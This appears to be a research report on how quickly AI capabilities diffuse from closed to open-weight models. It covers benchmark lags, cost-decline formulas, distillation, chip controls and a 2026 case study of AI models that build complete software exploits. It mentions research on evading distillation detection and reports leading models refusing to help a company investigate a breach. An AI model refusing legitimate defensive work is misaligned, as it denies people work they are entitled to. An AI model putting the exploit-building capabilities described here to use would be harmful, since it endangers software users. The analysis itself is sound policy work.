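Measuring the lag at separate score marks tends to give longer lags than Raschka's method. Suppose closed models passed 50% on a test in January and 60% in April, and an open-weight model jumped from 45% to 60% in July. Raschka's method uses only the final score, so it would give a lag of three months. Using separate marks would give six months at 50% and three months at 60%, an average of 4.5. This does not explain the difference in lag between public and private tests, because the analysis used the same method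 for both.

Other problems may make the lag measured on private tests too long. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured service can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped its closed models. The true difference between the lags on public and private tests is therefore probably smaller than estimated, but CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented machines and still found a long lag. On balance, training towards tests makes lags measured on public benchmarks too short.

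### Long tasks and expert work

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones on long tasks, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long a task would take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, its open-weight counterpart can manage tasks of about 7 hours.

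The 4.4-month lag on long tasks is no longer than many estimates of the lag for AI in general, so it doesn't show that open-weight models are especially far behind on such tasks. Other results Mozilla collected do show a particular weakness with long documents and expert work. When models had to find several facts in a text of about a million tokens (words or parts of words), Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

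Kimi K3 was only two points behind Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's main index. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which implies that it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Kimi K3 ranked first in a website-building contest when it entered. Developers of open-weight models had reported many of these results themselves. Mozilla favours open AI, so its account of the weaknesses is more credible than its account of the strengths.

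The average lag therefore probably underestimates the gap for expert work and long documents, and may overestimate it for some kinds of coding. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in hacking.

### Models that laboratories have not released

All these estimates count from the day a closed model became publicly available, but its developer had the capability earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider a case in which Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Developers can also publish papers late. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and DeepMind its Gopher paper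 about nine months later, partly to delay wide access.

Counting the lag from a closed model's public release leaves out the time its developer had the capability before then. If Claude Fable 5.1 had existed for 114 days before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would have been 178 days instead of 64 when its weights came out. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how long the model existed before release. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge the problem, but neither could correct for it, because an index can include only models that someone has tested and reported on.

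This bias affects only some questions. The 64-day figure, counted from release, is right for measuring how long the public waited between paid access and free weights. But a measure of how long a laboratory had to study a dangerous capability before everyone could download it should start from the first internal tests.

The bias can also change over time. If closed developers keep their best models private for longer, the public frontier will advance more slowly, and open-weight models will seem to catch up even if they gain nothing on the laboratories' internal models. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that this explains the faster catching up they found, because GPT-4's delay before release was longer than the one they assumed for Mythos, but two models, one with an assumed date, are too few to settle the question. A longer delay could also slow open-weight developers themselves, because they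 cannot train on a model's outputs until they can use it.

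## Why an AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce

The first developer to reach a given level of AI performance usually pays the most for it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell almost fourfold a year. Even at that rate, a small developer would trail a much richer one by years. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only months because their developers can build on the leaders' work. Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it.

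### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Money buys calculations, and calculations produce performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on training and p is the model's performance. The function f_h gives the number of calculations the money buys, which rises as chips improve. The function f_a gives the performance those calculations produce, which rises as algorithms improve.

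Both improvements reduce the spending needed for a fixed level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also let a developer get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a large company reaches a capability first, followed by a smaller company and then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has used the same advances to train a much better model.

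Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each model, a follower spends $1 million, and the cost of reproducing a given capability falls sixfold a year. After 2.6 years, the follower can afford to reproduce the leader's original model. But by then the leader's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the follower is still 2.6 years behind.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending barely improves them and other developers can catch up. Language models do not seem to be near a ceiling in general, although they could reach one on particular tasks.

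### How long until a smaller budget is enough

If a capability first cost C and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it costs C / r^t after t years. An actor with a budget of B can therefore afford it after:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate comes from measuring how much capability rose with extra computing within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single set of methods, and attributing the rest of the progress in leading models to better algorithms. If the cost also falls sixfold each year, a capability that first cost $100 million costs $1 million after about 2.6 years and $10,000 after about 5.1 years.

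The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The plausible range runs from 1 (no fall) to 50, depending on the Llama family. The sixfold figure also leaves out cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would raise r to 7.8. The paper uses an older estimate of threefold for algorithms alone.

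*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives much higher figures. It traced how the least computing used to reach each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The post's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic in the comments objected that later models were more likely to have been trained towards the tests, but still forecast a fall of about 13-fold in one year at one level.

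| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Basis | Years until $10 million is enough | Years until $1 million is enough | Years until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate, algorithms only | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 7.8 | The same, with cheaper chips | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | The LessWrong author's overall view | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
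| 60 | The LessWrong weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

All the rows start from a $100 million capability. The last column is the least reliable, because the formula assumes that costs fall at the same rate at every budget. Some advances, including the transformer design behind modern language models, save proportionally more computing in large training runs than in small ones, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A rate measured among large models may therefore not hold for budgets as small as $10,000.

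The formula also assumes that the follower has the necessary data and skill, knows the latest methods and gets the training right without much trial and error. But Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu) used much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

Finally, C is rising for new capabilities. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and reached an annualized rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the cost of a leading model grew that fast, a $100 million model this year would be followed by a $400 million model next year. With r = 6, someone with $1 million would wait 2.6 years to reproduce the first and 3.3 years to reproduce the second. Any fixed capability would still spread, but people on a fixed budget would fall further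 behind the leaders.

### Why rivals catch up sooner

Many rivals are sizeable companies. If costs fall sixfold a year (r = 6), a company with half the leader's budget needs only 4.6 months to catch up, and one with a tenth needs 15 months. Several Chinese developers are closer to a tenth. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Yet the estimated lags of open-weight models in 2026 range from about two to ten months, so something besides falling costs must be helping their developers.

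Knowledge of earlier work helps others reproduce a capability. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. AlphaFold 2 had an average score of about 90% in the field's main competition, where the academics' program would have scored about 80%. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much computing as training o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

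Developers learn from published papers, from people hired from competitors, and from simply knowing that something is possible. Leaders also learn from their rivals, particularly those that publish their model weights. Even a follower that understands a new method immediately may need three months to train a model with it. Shared knowledge is probably why a tenfold advantage in computing power matters less than it might, but it is unlikely to eliminate that advantage.

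### How much distillation contributes

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It helps followers more than leaders, since leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

In a small experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on school-level arithmetic problems rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.4% after training only on questions and final answers. On harder mathematics, worked solutions raised the score to between 12% and 16%, while questions and final answers alone raised it to 11%. The large gain on the easy problems may partly come from learning how to set out an answer, because a model that starts below 1% is probably failing at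 more than arithmetic.

Results for larger models vary just as much. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller Qwen models reduced the computing needed several-fold on a test of science questions and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Larger distilled models still scored higher. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which narrows a tenfold gap in computing but doesn't close it. A threefold reduction, for example, would shorten the 15-month wait at r = 6 to about 8 months, within the range of measured lags.

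People who train models tend to think outsiders exaggerate the effect of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mainly gives a model a good start, and that the largest gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that reinforcement learning can work without distilled examples, though less efficiently. Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay experts to write the examples instead, as American companies do, but that distillation is much cheaper. Beren's employer, Zyphra, also uses distillation.

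Lambert makes a similar case in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* and expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Kimi K3 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have learned much from it. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where its models are weak, such as advanced physics.

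Others consider distillation central. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a deliberate effort by Chinese researchers to copy the reasoning of American models, including work on avoiding detection. This is good evidence of intent, but it does not measure how much distillation helps. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, argues that even a small contribution from distillation matters if it replaces the expensive last step from a strong model to a nearly leading one.

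The closest thing to a direct test of how much time distillation saves began when American companies made it harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. One anonymous account is not conclusive, but together with the computing estimates it suggests that distillation saves followers months rather than years.

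### Stolen and published weights

Someone who steals a model's weights skips the cost of training. The Soviet Union still had to build a nuclear industry after Klaus Fuchs handed over the American bomb design, but a thief with a model's weights needs only suitable computers. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. If the theft happens before the developer releases the model, the thief might have the capability before any paying customer. The formula cannot predict when a theft will happen, because that depends on the developer's security and the thief's skill, and hardly at all on what the model cost.

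A developer can also give the weights away, which is the main reason the public gets capable models so soon. The public only has to wait for one company that can afford a $100 million training run to publish the resulting model, and more companies can afford such a run as costs fall. A published model also gives other developers a starting point, so they can spend their money on improving it.

### The cost of running a model

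A developer pays for training once, but users pay for computing each time they run the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $1 in two to three years.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a home computer with a single gaming graphics chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 in late July 2025, and the full version of o1 had scored 52 almost eight months before. The Qwen model still trailed o1 on a test of difficult science questions, with 71% to o1's 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune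 small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer.

That estimate is sixteen months old, and Epoch AI does not appear to have updated it. There is little newer evidence. Tunguz reports in *Gemma 4 vs GPT 4o* that a model small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o after 23 months, but only on an old test of short programming problems. Ahmad Osman forecast in a 2026 talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that a gaming chip would run a model as good as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. He called this conservative, but it would be a longer lag than Epoch AI measured in 2025.

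Even when a model is cheap to run, a company with a large data centre has an advantage over someone with one graphics chip, because it can run thousands of copies at once. This matters for work that many copies can share, such as searching a large program for flaws.

### Chip controls

Export controls on chips reduce the computing a rival can buy, which lowers B in the formula. At r = 6, halving a rival's budget delays it by 4.6 months, and cutting the budget to a tenth delays it by 15 months. At r = 20, the delays are under 3 months and about 9 months. Chip controls therefore delay a rival less when algorithms improve faster. They also do nothing about weights that are already public.

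Chinese companies had got around American export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the controls, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of them. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

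Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' unnamed sources. Less frequent releases would increase the average lag behind the frontier even if each new model were as close to it at release as before. Suppose every Moonshot model is two months behind at release and no other company publishes anything better before the next one. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would then raise the average lag from five months to eight and the peak from eight months to fourteen.

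The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are companies' expectations from the rule's first week, and the companies may find other suppliers, smuggle chips or manage with less computing power. China's own chip production could also grow, although Epoch AI thought in April that the gap in computing was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

### Secret methods and fewer open releases

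Leading developers now publish much less about how they train their models. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If secrecy meant that followers' costs fell threefold a year instead of sixfold, a capability that first cost $100 million would take 4.2 years to fall to $1 million, instead of 2.6. But methods are hard to keep secret when employees change jobs, and several companies may make the same discovery independently. Developers can also delay distillation by offering their best models only to selected customers, or to nobody.

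Companies' policies on publishing weights change often. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next models closed at first and eventually publish versions of them. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu became more open, publishing the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1.

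Because the public needs only one company willing to publish, a change of policy at one company usually makes little difference. The effect would be larger if all the Chinese developers stopped publishing at once, whether for commercial reasons or on government orders. By Raschka's figures, the public's lag would then double to about six months, which is the lag of Amazon's Ergo.

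## Hacking ability in AI, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. On 28 August, 143 days after the announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, letting anyone download a model that can also build complete exploits, though probably not as well as Mythos Preview.

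| Access stage | Event in 2026 | Days since first demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 0 |
| 2. Replication | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by July | at most 115 |
| 3. Sale or service to outsiders | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, 9 June | 63 |
| 4. Ordinary use | GLM-5.3's weights, 28 August | 143 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was close in hacking ability to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the version Glasswing's members received. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on a simulated attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Fable 5 reached paying customers sooner, but it passed requests about hacking to a weaker model, so customers were not supposed to get the full capability.

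Few people could run GLM-5.3 at home. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the full version at 1,508 gigabytes and the most compressed one at 217. It points out that anyone with suitable hardware could also have afforded $20 for access to a closed model, although that model's developer could block them.

### What Mythos Preview added

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The simulated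 network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found clear evidence of a jump in Mythos Preview's abilities only in building exploits. On an index of about fifteen tests, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

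The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but the organisations were also putting much more effort into searching, because Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already searched.

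### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 because of a US government directive, although the directive did not ask for a complete shutdown. Geopolitical Monitor reports that on 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably enforce this, so it took the model offline for everyone. The government reportedly acted because of a weakness in the model's safeguards.

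Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that at the end of June officials lifted the restrictions and a bar on the public release of OpenAI's latest model. They also report that Anthropic considered the weakness common to many openly available models.

On 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had gained access to models nearly as good as the leading ones just as the government was keeping the best one from defenders. Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That was premature, because GLM-5.2 was still well short of Mythos Preview, but the argument became stronger ten weeks later.

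### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. During that time, the company gave selected security partners access and worked on the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" in its documentation and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if the training improved the model's ability to build exploits more than Z.ai had intended.

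GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from further training. Z.ai reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 within 73 days. CAISI had measured 32% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released between the two GLM models. Estimates based on the cost of training a model from scratch would leave out this kind of improvement, which other developers with enough skill and computing power could also make.

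### How far behind the open-weight models were

In July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking ability. It used simulated networks and 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

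On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also stall because it plans poorly over a long attack. The overall gap of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had found internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

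The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek price overstates the saving, because that model got less far than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. A fairer comparison is on the narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved every time, where Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

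Two other estimates from before GLM-5.3 agree fairly well with AISI's.

- CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, although its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old.
- Lyptus Research put the gap at about 5.7 months, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports. The length of hacking task that leading models could manage was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could manage tasks about half as long.

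AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By Epoch AI's figures, if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, closed models on the old trend would have reached its level around November 2026. Open-weight models four to seven months behind that trend would have reached it between March and June 2027.

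GLM-5.3 came much sooner, but it may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's estimate of 16 October, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That was late January to late February, before Mythos Preview, if the gap is counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If it is counted back from the date of the estimate, the period is mid-March to mid-April, which includes the Mythos announcement.

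Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was weaker. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model. If each scenario was run the same number of times, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23% of runs. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of runs on a similar Irregular test, though the scenarios may have differed.

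The 143-day lag therefore applies to the ability to build complete exploits without help. It is better treated as a minimum for matching Mythos Preview's performance.

### The disclosures of October

A wave of serious vulnerabilities became public in October, and some people began to call the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) listed eight incidents or groups of flaws from about a week. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Details leaked before a fix was available, and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency updates (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

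Attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell by 23 October (Cimpanu, *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, 2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on its products' management pages that customers had left open to the internet (The Hacker News, *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces*, 2026).

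Two critical flaws also came to light in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. One affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026). *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used the other against the Alpine Linux project, but The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes only an attempt. Alpine rebuilt its server and found that upgrading GitLab had not removed the flaw, because a separate component also needed an update.

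The damage clearly linked to these flaws was limited compared with the alarm they caused. The ransomware attack in Cimpanu's headline affected more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies, but the attackers had listed their victims by 12 October, before the disclosures on Silcock's list. A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed at the end of the month, but hackers often targeted such exchanges long before AI could help them.

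It is also unclear how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the wave. The number of recorded flaws had already risen sharply in April and May, when only closed models had this level of ability. Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and Z.ai says its own GLM models have found over 2,400, so a rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are doing more. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an earlier GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure in September, but attacks that fast were happening before GLM-5.3 too. The public evidence on these attacks does not separate the effects of open-weight models from those of closed models, ordinary hacking and more intensive searching.

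Experiments give better evidence of what GLM-5.3 makes possible. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested it on the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model built a working exploit using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. This cost about $1,000 per version, after more than $100,000 of research and preparation. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The exploits for the latest Firefox versions also needed another flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

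Both browsers now receive weekly updates, but the fastest successful attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for users. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Shortly before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He thought an open Mythos would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating what was already happening.

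The warnings in April had been much stronger. Anthropic said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to irresponsible actors. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", a warning Lambert considers more reasonable.

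On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it. But Lambert was nervous, and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, and noted that an exploit is only one step in a real attack.

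The main weakness in Lambert's argument is that defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for 143 days when GLM-5.3 appeared. If GLM-5.3's release caused little damage, that may be partly because defenders had already fixed many of the flaws it could have found. An open release of Mythos in April would have given them no head start, and Mythos would probably have been better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' lead. Events since August cannot show whether restricting Mythos Preview prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

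But the most alarming predictions have not come true so far either. People who expected disaster soon after such a model became public should now be less confident of it, though a few months is too short to rule it out. The prediction is also hard to test because "disaster" is vague.

Anthropic remained concerned after GLM-5.3's release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this assessment, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals in their tests.

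### Attempts to lengthen the lag

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders little time compared with the months Glasswing's members had. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to try to make it less capable of hacking.

This may not have been enough. Shortly before the weights came out on 4 November, Ament and colleagues wrote that early test results suggested the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Other developers can also train the published model further, and Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests this could restore much of the lost ability.

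OpenAI has released its specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already requiring organisations to register for their models most capable of building exploits. Registration delays public access to the capability only until someone publishes a comparable model.

It can also exclude defenders. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools as much as large companies do, according to Baptista and Chen. Axios reports, for example, that when Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, investigated a breach of its own systems, it used GLM-5.2 because leading American models refused to help.

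## Why the lag is decades in some fields and months in others

The public waited 42 years for one-metre satellite pictures and less than five months for AI that can build complete exploits. The table shows the lags, in years from first demonstration, for one fixed capability in each of the eight cases.

| Case | Fixed capability | First demonstrated | Replication | Sale or service | Ordinary use | Main obstacle |
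|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A nuclear explosive | 1945 | 4 | None known | Not reached | Fissile material |
| Satellites | One-metre pictures | 1963 | Uncertain | 36 | 42 | Government permission, film cameras |
| Biotechnology | Copying DNA by PCR | 1985 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Practical skill |
| Drugs | Fentanyl and its variants | about 1960 | about 19 (illicit) | about 9 (as a medicine) | over 50 (illicit) | Small illicit market |
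| Encryption | Public-key encryption | 1973 | 3 | about 12 | 18 | Slow computers |
| Software exploits | EternalBlue | By early 2012 | None known before the leak | None known | about 5 | Secrecy |
| AI models | Reasoning like o1-preview's | 2024 | 0.4 at most | 0 | 0 by subscription, 0.4 as free weights | Cost of training |
| AI hacking | Building complete exploits | 2026 | 0.3 at most | 0.2, with safeguards | 0.4 | Developers' restrictions |

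Choosing a different capability would change some rows considerably. PCR reached people with little skill in less than half the median time for a laboratory technique. Free weights for a model comparable to GPT-3 took 26 months to appear, which is still far faster than satellite pictures spread.

### Materials, money and skill

Scarce material best explains the lag for nuclear weapons. Outsiders could work out a credible design from open literature, but no private group is known to have obtained enough uranium or plutonium and built a bomb. In other fields, the lag was sometimes long even though materials were plentiful. Public-key encryption needs no special material but still took 18 years to reach ordinary computer users, and chemists could read about fentanyl for decades before dealers sold it widely.

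High capital cost limits who can launch a satellite or train a leading AI model, but a country's wealth is a poor guide to whether it will get the bomb. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counted seven countries that launched a dedicated nuclear weapons project before 1970, and all seven succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. China built the bomb while very poor and short of food, whereas oil-rich Iraq and Libya spent heavily and failed.

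In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans blames bad management for slow nuclear weapons projects. He accepts that the bomb has become technically easier to build, but thinks such projects are as hard to manage as ever. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who controlled the Iraqi project, asked how long the first working centrifuge would take. The team's leader privately thought it would take two years but said one, and was given 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. In Libya, inspectors found much of the equipment from the Khan network still in its packing crates. Three late successes are very few to average, and Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure. Even so, Iraq and Libya clearly had more money than they could use well.

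Training costs do not determine how long the public waits for AI either, because some companies give their trained models away.

Losing tacit knowledge can delay even the original inventor. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) recounts that the United States needed ten years and over $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. Few records of the process survived from the 1980s, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. But the criminals who used EternalBlue after the leak needed hardly any of the skill that had gone into building it. A lack of tacit knowledge delays people who have to make something themselves much more than people who can get a finished copy.

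### Laws, secrecy and rival developers

Licensing rules explain part of the wait for sharp satellite pictures, and a patent kept a cheap HIV drug from South African patients. Export rules did much less to keep PGP from foreigners, who could download it. Nor does a technology necessarily spread because it isn't banned. Dealers ignored most nitazenes for decades, although no international controls applied to them. Hymans credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with closing the easiest routes to nuclear weapons, but argues that its controls became formidable only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after weapons projects began to slow.

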